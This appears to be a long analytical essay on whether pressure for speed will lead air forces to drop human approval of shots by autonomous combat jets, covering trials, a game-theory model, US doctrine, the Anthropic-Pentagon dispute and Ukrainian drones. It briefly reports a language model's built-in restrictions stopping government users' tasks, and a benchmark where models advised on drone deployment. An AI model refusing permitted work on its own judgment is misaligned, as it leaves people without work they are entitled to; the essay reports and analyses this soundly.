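Pilots can block good decisions as well as miss bad ones, and they are more likely to block a good one when the jet finds its own way to carry out a task. In September 2026 a test pilot who had flown CCA trials argued in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, that supervisors must learn to recognise behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected".

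Pilots traditionally treat surprising behaviour from a machine as a malfunction. That makes sense for an ordinary autopilot, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, but the newer software may find a solution that its supervisor never considered. In the test pilot's example, a patrol area loses one corner. A human would probably fly along the new boundary, whereas the software might cut across the area to cover more of it. A supervisor who didn't expect this might mistake it for a malfunction and call the jet back.

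But the software can also surprise people by being wrong. On its first live flight on one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a given height and speed while staying inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and the test pilot took over and put the aircraft on a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the test, but a fighter pilot in combat won't have one. The test pilot expects that, without better guidance, operators under stress will reject whatever they do not understand.

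The test pilot proposes that the Air Force give pilots that guidance in a manual on supervising such software. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, since a task that is easy for a person may be hard for the machine, and it would express the risk as a probability. It would also consider how much attention the operator has to spare.

This argument is convincing for flying, where a pilot who lets an odd manoeuvre continue can usually still correct it, but much less so for weapons. The test pilot expects that the software may one day control the whole flight "except for target selection and weapon employment". If the software recommends firing at an aircraft the pilot thought was friendly, this surprising recommendation may be correct. The pilot still has good reason to refuse without other evidence, because a missile launched by mistake cannot be called back.

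## Could a faster adversary make the veto too costly to keep?

A pilot needs several seconds to check a doubtful shot, and an enemy whose jets fire without permission could use those seconds to shoot first. Some officials and analysts conclude that air forces will have to give up human approval whether they want to or not. Their argument goes like this:

1. Software decides faster than a person can.
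2. In air combat, the side that decides faster usually wins.
3. Some opponent will therefore let its aircraft fire without human approval.
4. An air force that still requires approval will lose to that opponent, so it has to stop requiring it.

Hardly anyone disputes that software is faster than humans. It is much less certain that speed decides most air battles, that opponents will stop requiring human approval, or that doing the same would be worth the mistakes the software makes.

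### Who makes the argument

On 2 December 2023, Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he had just called time the critical factor on the battlefield. He said people could supervise the AI and watch what it was doing, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose".

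Taken literally, this rules out both kinds of veto. If a supervisor loses by intervening, the power to stop a shot is as useless as the power to approve one. But Kendall still wanted people to answer for the result. In the same session he said that laws bind people, not machines, and asked what institutions must do before they field such weapons. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) adds that he dismissed the idea of a "rogue robot" that shoots at everything in sight.

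Kendall's later remarks were more cautious about what the United States should do and more pessimistic about its opponents. He told Breaking Defense in July 2024 that the country would keep its policy of human control. He warned that its adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their constraints further as the fighting got harder. In July 2026 he argued for letting AI decide once it outperforms people, but added that "you got to be confident of that", as Stassis reported. This test is harder to meet than the one he set in 2023, because software can act quickly long before it makes good decisions.

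Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had described the same pressure in March 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes him as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than humans can react to, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He then conceded that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete.

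*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that systems which rely less on human decisions will dominate, leaving people to train and improve the software between battles. It compares an autonomous group of warships to the computer strategy game StarCraft 2 and says that, from a machine-learning perspective, they differ only in "scale and consequences". But the game identifies hostile units for the software, which nobody does for a jet that meets an unidentified aircraft.

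Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, accept that speed gives a tactical advantage and that militaries will pursue it, and they conclude that governments should ban autonomous weapons before the race begins. Michael Horowitz examined speed in warfare in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". In a talk on the same subject, he discussed how faster operations and weaker human control affect arms races and deterrence, according to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He has also pointed out that a military fighting at machine speed can lose a conflict faster as well as win it faster, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

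### What the dogfights tested

People who think speed wins usually cite the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. Software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' programs and then a human pilot, whom it defeated 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes its manoeuvres as aggressive and precise. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

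One of the event's hosts, a weapons school graduate, called the software's aim "superhuman" but warned that it had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which never happens in war (Aviation Today, 2020). DARPA had chosen the dogfight because it is where pilots start their training. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, pilots must master these basic manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

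The software moved from the simulator to a real aircraft, the X-62A, the modified F-16 in which Kendall later flew. When the X-62A first flew under AI control in 2022, it behaved differently in some ways than it had in simulations, though the testers told DARPA (2023) that they had no major problems. In September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with the two jets meeting nose to nose, an officer at the Air Force's test pilot school told The Debrief (*ACE Program*).

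By May 2024 the X-62A had flown about two dozen such dogfights. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores. Copp watched the flight that carried Kendall, in which the jets passed within 1,000 feet of each other at over 550 miles an hour. Kendall said after landing that he would trust this software to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight gave him little basis for that, because the software had spent the hour manoeuvring against an aircraft that everyone knew was the opponent.

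*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A still lacked: real-world sensors, enemy interference, opponents who don't cooperate, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. In a follow-on project, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study fights among several aircraft that can each see only part of the situation.

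In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to fly the X-62A past its safety limits to test software that keeps the aircraft within them, in effect by overriding the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 tests. The result makes it easier to trust such a jet near other aircraft, but it has no bearing on whether the jet should wait for permission to shoot.

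All this is good evidence that software can outfly a person at close range when it knows exactly where the opponent is, but it does not compare a jet that needs human approval with one that does not. The pilot who lost in 2020 was slower at flying and aiming, and he did not need anyone's permission to fire. To test the veto, researchers would have to put the same software in both jets and make only one wait for human approval, which neither the trials nor the X-62A flights did.

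### Fast flying and fast permission

An uncrewed jet can turn, aim and dodge at the software's speed while a person still decides whom it may attack. The veto slows only the decision to attack, and at long range that delay may not matter.

Suppose two identical jets are closing at 600 metres a second, and each should launch its missile at 40 kilometres. Only one needs approval to launch, which takes 12 seconds. If the jets detect each other at 80 kilometres, both can launch on time because the approval can be completed before they reach launch range.

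If the two jets detect each other only at 45 kilometres, the one that needs no approval still launches at 40, but the other has to wait until they are 37.8 kilometres apart. It fires nearly four seconds later, which could decide the fight. But detecting the enemy 10 kilometres sooner would give the person almost 17 more seconds, so a better sensor would solve the problem without changing the veto.

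Software can also give the pilot more time to decide. If it identifies an aircraft in 5 seconds instead of 20, the pilot gains 15 seconds to think. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes this argument about nuclear early warning, where faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders longer to decide how to respond. The argument also applies to air combat, provided that commanders do not use the time saved to make each pilot supervise more jets.

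Waiting for approval is much more dangerous in a dogfight, during a mass attack or under jamming. Stealthy aircraft may also detect each other only when they are already within firing range. An air force might therefore let its jets fire without approval, both to save a few seconds and to keep them fighting when they have no radio link. Altmann and Sauer note that a weapon that needs no link avoids the delay and gives the enemy no link to disrupt.

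Most of the research is on dogfighting, the kind of fight in which speed matters most. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that researchers most often give their software dogfighting tasks, even though combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main type. The first American CCAs will mostly fight at long range, so the dogfight results probably exaggerate what an enemy would gain by removing the human.

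### When each side's best choice depends on the other's

The last step of the argument, that everyone must follow the first air force to delegate, is a claim about strategy. A small model can show when it holds. Two opposing air forces each choose whether to keep the veto or to delegate, meaning that their jets fire without approval of each shot. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Three quantities matter:

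- *g* is the gain from being the only side that delegates.
- *l* is the loss from being the only side that does not.
- *e* is the cost of the machine errors that a side suffers if it delegates and that the veto would have prevented.

If both sides keep the veto, each scores 0. If both delegate, their advantages in speed cancel out, but each still pays for its errors. One side's scores are therefore:

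| | The opponent keeps the veto | The opponent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps the veto | 0 | −*l* |
| This side delegates | *g* − *e* | −*e* |

Against an opponent who keeps the veto, delegating pays only if *e* is smaller than *g*. Against one who delegates, it pays only if *e* is smaller than *l*. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 10, the outcome depends on how costly the errors are:

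| Cost of errors | Best reply to an opponent who keeps the veto | Best reply to an opponent who delegates | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delegate (2 rather than 0) | Delegate (−2 rather than −10) | Both delegate |
| 6 | Keep (0 rather than −2) | Delegate (−6 rather than −10) | Both keep, or both delegate |
| 12 | Keep (0 rather than −8) | Keep (−10 rather than −12) | Both keep |

When errors lower a side's score by only 2, the speed argument is right. Each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and end up at −2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would have scored 0 if they had kept the veto, but a side that kept it alone would lose 10.

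When the penalty for errors is 12, an air force does better by keeping the veto even if its opponent has given it up, because its own jets' mistakes would hurt it more than the opponent's speed does.

When the penalty for errors is 6 points, neither side has a reason to delegate while the other keeps the veto. Once both have delegated, neither has a reason to restore the veto alone, even though each is 6 points worse off than when both kept it.

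A fourth possibility is that one side delegates and the other does better by keeping its veto. This happens if the harm from errors is less than the advantage of being the only side to delegate, but greater than the disadvantage of being the only side not to. Those conditions might hold if firing without approval helps mainly in a surprise attack and the defender can protect itself by other means.

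The values of *g* and *l* will differ between missions. In a long-range fight with time to spare, both may be close to zero, so even rare errors are enough reason to keep the veto. Both are much larger when an enemy jams every link or attacks with a hundred aircraft at once. Two air forces could therefore both keep the veto in one kind of battle and both abandon it in another.

Better software lowers *e*, which moves the game towards the Prisoner's Dilemma. This weakens the hope that progress in AI will make the veto safer to keep. But *e* includes political damage as well as lost aircraft. If a government's voters or allies would punish it for letting machines decide to kill, better software does not remove that part of *e*.

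*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI language models, includes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous strike drones and deploying them quickly. The two countries stay roughly equal if both limit the drones, but one that speeds ahead alone gains a decisive edge in the air. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits. Because the scenario assumes the dilemma, it isn't evidence of whether real air forces face one.

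### Why beliefs about the opponent matter

In the middle case, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability, in one side's judgement, that the opponent will delegate. Delegating is then the better choice if

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *e* > −*p* × *l*, which gives *p* > (*e* − *g*) ÷ (*l* − *g*).

With a gain of 4, a loss of 10 and a harm from errors of 6, an air force should delegate if it sees more than a one-third chance that its opponent will. At a 40% chance, it should therefore delegate even though the opponent will probably keep the veto. The threshold rises to five sixths if the harm from errors is 9, and falls to one sixth if it is 5.

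Two air forces could therefore both delegate even though neither planned to. Suppose each privately intends to keep the veto but thinks there is an even chance that the other is lying about keeping its own. With an error penalty of 6, both are past the threshold for delegating. Each delegates to protect itself, then takes the other's decision as proof that it was right.

Secrecy makes it hard for governments to verify whether a rival has kept the human veto. Altmann and Sauer note that whether a weapon needs human approval may depend on a single checkbox in its software, so a jet that waits for a person can look identical from outside to one that does not. No government would let a rival inspect the code, and even if one did, engineers could change it back within minutes. Planners who cannot check tend to assume the worst. Kendall did so in 2024 when he predicted that adversaries would drop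 their restraints under stress, and an opponent's planners could easily predict the same of the United States.

Beliefs about an adversary's capabilities can matter even when they are wrong. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) lists the perceived potential of AI capabilities, "whether they exist or not", as a factor in deterrence. Horowitz likewise holds that governments' beliefs about the speed of war influence them more than its actual speed.

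A series of crisis simulations in early 2023 gives some reason to doubt that a faster adversary would force a military to give up the veto. In the simulations, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The differences had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally combined diplomatic, economic and other measures as they would in any crisis. But the simulations dealt with national strategy, and an officer who has just lost six jets to an enemy that seems to fire instantly may react more strongly than someone managing a simulated crisis.

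Air forces can also misjudge their own software. Horowitz describes a typical cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later, after it has improved, trust it too little. In the model, an air force in the first phase might believe that errors will lower its payoff by 2 when they will really lower it by 12. It would then delegate and blame competition, even though keeping the veto would have served it better whatever its opponent did. In the later phase, the air force would keep a veto that no longer prevented enough errors to be worth the delay.

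### What happened in a wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame to see how autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict between states. Their report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), found that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

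Both findings make the middle case look more dangerous. To warn the enemy, a commander might give jets more freedom to fire, hoping the enemy would back down. But the enemy could reasonably take this as evidence that the commander was about to delegate completely, which would raise *p* and push the enemy towards doing the same. The researchers also thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

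One exploratory game is weak evidence of how often this would happen in war. The players knew that nobody would die, and a different group might have used the settings differently. But the game does show that people can escalate by accident in this way without being foolish, so the risk is worth planning for.

Wargames are much less useful for finding out whether faster jets win. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial tabletop game adapted to include remotely operated and fully autonomous ground vehicles. To add these vehicles, the researchers had to change the rules and the statistics that determine how well each vehicle fights. If designers assume that an autonomous jet shoots first, it will win more battles, but that result only reflects their assumption.

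### Would the public accept delegation if an enemy did it first?

A democratic government might keep the veto because its voters want it to. Altmann and Sauer cite a poll, published in 2013, in which a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 40% opposed them strongly. An online poll in 14 languages had a similar result, although people who choose to answer an online poll may not be typical.

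These polls are old, and people answered them in peacetime. Someone who opposes such weapons in general might support them after an enemy's autonomous jets had shot down dozens of American pilots. If so, public opposition would be weakest when the pressure to delegate was greatest. It would still help in the middle case by making each side slower to move first, but it would be a poor safeguard once an opponent had visibly given up human approval.

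### Wrong shots can lose wars too

The speed argument is based on the aircraft that an air force loses by waiting, and tends to leave out those lost by firing too soon. Suppose that delegation lets a fleet shoot down 10 more enemy jets in a week, but that its jets also destroy 4 friendly fighters that a pilot would have recognised. If the air force values each friendly fighter and its pilot as much as three enemy jets, its losses are equivalent to 12 enemy jets, which outweighs the 10 it gained. Destroying an airliner could do far more harm, for instance if an ally responded by closing its bases.

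Fast systems can repeat such mistakes before anybody notices. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's forces too quickly for a person to step in, which gives armed forces a selfish reason to keep people involved. Horowitz also doubts that commanders would rush to hand over control. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work", he writes, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work. He was writing mainly about nuclear forces, where a mistake would do far more harm than in air combat, so commanders of uncrewed jets may be readier to take the risk.

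The model also assumes that errors do a side the same harm whether or not its opponent delegates. When both sides delegate, their software may interact in ways neither has tested. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from 2011, when two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. In May 2010, automated trading played an essential role in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, which stopped when an automatic mechanism suspended trading. Two hostile air forces have no higher authority that could suspend the fighting in this way.

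Altmann and Sauer most fear a crisis in which armed swarms from both sides are flying close together and a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. One side's software fires, the other's fires back, and a war begins before anyone has looked at the data. During the Cold War, people had minutes or hours to check false warnings of nuclear attack, and they decided to hold back.

If such interactions add 5 to the loss from errors when both sides delegate, the middle case changes. An air force facing an opponent who has delegated would score −11 by copying it and −10 by keeping the veto, so it should keep the veto even though its opponent is faster. This conclusion holds only if the air force includes the risk of an accidental war in its score, and officers who plan a single battle may not.

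*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of removing human control outweigh the military benefits. In the model, this conclusion holds when errors have serious consequences. When the consequences are minor, each government may agree that removing human control is worse for the world as a whole and still do it, because its own air force gets the benefit while its opponent bears part of the risk.

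An air force whose opponent lets software authorize lethal force can also try to deceive that software instead of giving up its own veto. Decoys work best against unsupervised aircraft, because no pilot is there to question a target's odd behavior. Each successful deception adds to the opponent's losses from errors, which may give it good reason to bring back human approval.

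## Have states loosened human control so far?

If competition is pushing governments to give up human approval, some of them should have started to loosen it. A government can do this by changing what its documents allow, by building weapons that could fire without human approval, or by ordering its forces to let weapons do so. In 2026 the United States changed some of the wording in its documents. Ukraine and Russia have built small drones that keep attacking after they lose their radio link. There is no comparable public evidence that a country has let a combat jet fire without a person's approval. But rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may shoot, are usually secret, so a government could make that change without outsiders knowing.

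### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

The clearest change in wording is in the US manual on joint targeting, the process the armed forces use to decide what to strike. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. In June, NDTV carried a report by Bloomberg News, whose journalists had read the revision. The Pentagon has not released it, although it is not classified, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders know the new text only through the passages Bloomberg quoted.

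A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The quoted words don't specify which actions. They could include releasing a weapon, in which case a person would no longer approve a strike beforehand but could still stop it. They could also cover only tasks such as sending a drone to photograph a suspected missile launcher, and a person might still have to approve the strike.

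A more explicit passage warns that the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is an official statement of the speed argument, although "may" makes it a forecast rather than an order. It also refers to what adversaries' technology can do, whereas the argument depends on whether they let that technology fire by itself.

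The manual also contains warnings, so it could be cited in support of either more autonomy or less. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It tells the forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

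The revision also added material on reducing civilian harm. It came a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The Joint Staff said the changes resulted from a process that took several years. Bloomberg could not establish whether the war in Iran had influenced them.

The manual does not authorize any aircraft to fire. A jet that picks its own targets would still need senior review under Directive 3000.09, and a commander's rules of engagement would have to allow its use. But doctrine affects what officers train for and what they ask engineers to build, so looser wording now could lead to weaker human control in ten years.

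#### The Pentagon's reply

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official described current practice and the chapter is about the future, so the official's account and the chapter's could both be true. The official's wording also lets the department decide which decisions are critical.

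Taken literally, the claim about selecting targets is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun or the automatic mode of Aegis. The official probably meant only newer software that learns from data. If so, the assurance doesn't cover older kinds of automation, which can also kill the wrong people.

On the same day, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for managing battles and choosing targets. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A commander who authorises a patrol box for an hour could claim to meet that standard.

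The US loosened its rules on military AI more generally in June, when the NSPM-11 memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that the older memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others, and that the new one has no equivalent. EPIC's complaint is about privacy and civil rights, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons.

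### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin work by 1 October.

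Published accounts of the project and the planned command describe no change in firing authority and do not mention who may approve a shot. According to the National Law Review, Hegseth's September memo assigns a small Pentagon office to recommend investments, coordinate staffing and requirements with the services, and try out a faster way of buying equipment. The services would keep most of the purchasing money.

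Under the November memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. These authorities appear to be the powers that the project wants from Congress, to buy equipment and run the command somewhat like a separate service. Delegating them would not let a jet choose its own targets, though the phrase could give that impression.

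The command could still affect the veto indirectly. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, and a rule requiring a trained supervisor for every few jets makes that harder. A Senate proposal for a similar command would also give that command authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for spreading autonomous weapons would help judge whether they were ready.

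The US Army's wording goes further. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up work on several autonomous systems so that troops have them by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reports. They include "autonomous fires", "fires" being the military term for artillery, rockets and missiles. The phrase does not specify whether a soldier will approve each target.

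The president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate has to confirm its four-star commander. Senators could use the confirmation hearing to ask who will authorise the command's weapons to fire.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, an American AI company that wanted its contract to exclude autonomous killing. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's large language model, Claude, since 2024. A large language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

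#### What each side asked for

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and make it available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

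Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* quotes the company's public version of this objection, that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". Because the objection is to the software's current quality, it would weaken as the software improved, unlike Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, which rested on people's rights.

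The Pentagon held that the law, not the supplier, should limit how it uses a product. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and he gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

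In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets it exclude a company from sensitive contracts. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as saying that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

#### A company's veto and a pilot's veto

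The veto that Hegseth objected to was the exclusion of a whole category of use in Anthropic's terms. Unlike a pilot with a veto, the company would have had no part in decisions about individual shots. On an ordinary reading, the terms would have let a pilot use Claude to sort intelligence and then approve an attack.

How much Anthropic's ban covered depends on what "lethal autonomous warfare" means, and Tan observes that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a commander approved a patrol box and a jet fired inside it, the ban might apply, or the Pentagon might argue that a human had already made the decision.

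Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, alleged that Anthropic had sought something closer to control over operations. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

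If Michael's account is accurate, he had good reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. But the call would have been a way to relax the ban, so the same terms would have been stricter without it.

The judge also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California order describes one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

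If a model refused a task in combat, its refusal would be a kind of veto that no person controls. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, the Pentagon worried that such a refusal could lead to deaths during active operations. That worry is reasonable for any software in a weapon, but it has little bearing on whether a pilot should approve each shot, because the pilot can refuse to fire whether or not the software follows instructions.

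#### Where the case stands

Anthropic went to court in two places because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. On 27 August the California judge struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, while noting that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe, the majority read the second law as covering unreliable products even when the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

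The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk unless Anthropic wins its next challenge.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of these November accounts, the court had not decided.

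Neither ruling decides whether a weapon may kill without human approval. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic's refusal to allow "mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare" as the reason for the designation, but the judges were considering how the government may treat a supplier. Directive 3000.09 still applies to the Pentagon's weapons, as it did before the dispute. None of these accounts connects Claude with the CCAs, which were flying with other companies' mission software.

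The dispute is better evidence of which options the Pentagon wants to keep open. If officials were certain that a human would always decide, they would have had little practical reason to reject a contract that required it. They may still have refused on principle, since accepting one supplier's limits invites others to set their own. The refusal doesn't prove that the Pentagon plans to let weapons fire by themselves, but it did remove one outside obstacle to doing so. Harris and Cho report that by May the department had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

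### Drones that finish an attack in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have changed their weapons more than their stated policies. Operators in the war fly most small attack drones by hand, using video from the drone's camera. The link often fails near the end of the flight because the target carries a jammer or because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. When that happens, a hand-flown drone usually misses.

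Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. The operator finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Russian videos from late 2023 appeared to show the Lancet, a small flying bomb that circles in search of a target, locking on this way.

In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that automatic navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, an army would need only one or two drones with automatic navigation for each hit, compared with about seven hand-flown ones. The estimates don't come from a controlled test, but even a smaller improvement would explain why both armies wanted the software. Bondar wrote that Ukraine had not yet achieved fully autonomous combat.

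With terminal guidance, a person has chosen the target and loses only the chance to cancel. A few reports go further and describe drones that choose targets themselves:

- In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, and that it had attacked without human oversight on a small scale.
- In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U used AI to search for and select targets by itself.

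Both claims need caution, because a company selling a drone has a reason to exaggerate what it can do, and an intelligence service has a reason to portray the enemy as reckless. Ukrainian engineers could examine the computer in a crashed V2U, and that computer is fairly good evidence of what the drone can do. It is much harder to tell from wreckage whether an operator had picked the target.

The drones therefore differ in how much a person decides:

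| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | What happens when the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown | The operator | It usually misses |
| Hand-flown over a fibre-optic cable | The operator | It has no radio link to jam |
| Terminal guidance | The operator, while the link works | The software completes the attack |
| Searches by itself | Software, within limits that people set | It can go on searching and attacking |

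Jamming doesn't always push armies towards autonomy. Since 2024, both sides have used fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them as they fly. The enemy cannot jam this link, so soldiers keep control of the drone until impact.

#### How much of this applies to jets

Combat jets cannot trail a cable as some small drones do, so an air force would have fewer ways to keep its link to them. In other respects, it has less reason to let a jet attack without human control. A small drone that loses contact just before impact is probably wasted, so its owner loses nothing by letting it finish the attack, whereas a jet that holds fire can fly home and return the next day.

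The time without human control also differs. At 25 metres a second, a small drone covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and the object the operator marked on the video will seldom have changed much by then. A jet that loses its link after receiving approval might take longer to fire, and other aircraft could appear in the meantime.

Terminal guidance resembles a modern air-to-air missile more than an uncrewed jet. Air forces have long accepted that such missiles complete an attack without further human input. A jet that finishes an approved attack after losing its link would go one step further. A jet that looks for new targets while out of contact would need a different authority, and the best-documented cases from Ukraine are not a precedent for that.

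The war supports part of the argument about competition. Under heavy jamming, both armies gave up the power to cancel a strike in its last seconds because they hit many more targets that way. But in the documented cases their operators mostly still chose the target, which suggests that an armed force under pressure may give up the veto in stages.

### What China and Russia do with uncrewed jets

Western officials often assume that China and Russia will let their aircraft fire without human approval. Frank Kendall predicted this in 2024 but cited no Chinese or Russian order that lets a jet choose its own targets.

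China displayed several types of uncrewed jet at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Two months later, its air force released a video of the uncrewed GJ-11 flying in formation with two crewed aircraft, a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D built for jamming. The video is evidence that China is practising flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together, but it doesn't show an attack or how one would be approved.

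China also has a two-seat version of the J-20. Many Western analysts infer that the second crew member will direct uncrewed jets. If they are right, China is adding a person to supervise the machines, which is evidence against the idea that it wants to remove human control. But a person can direct a jet without approving each of its shots, so the second seat is only weak evidence about the veto.

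Chinese research on air combat has the same limits as the American trials. In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese experiment in which a small drone flown by AI beat one flown by a person on the ground. The experiment tested manoeuvring, and both sides knew who the opponent was. It doesn't show who would authorise a Chinese jet to fire in a war.

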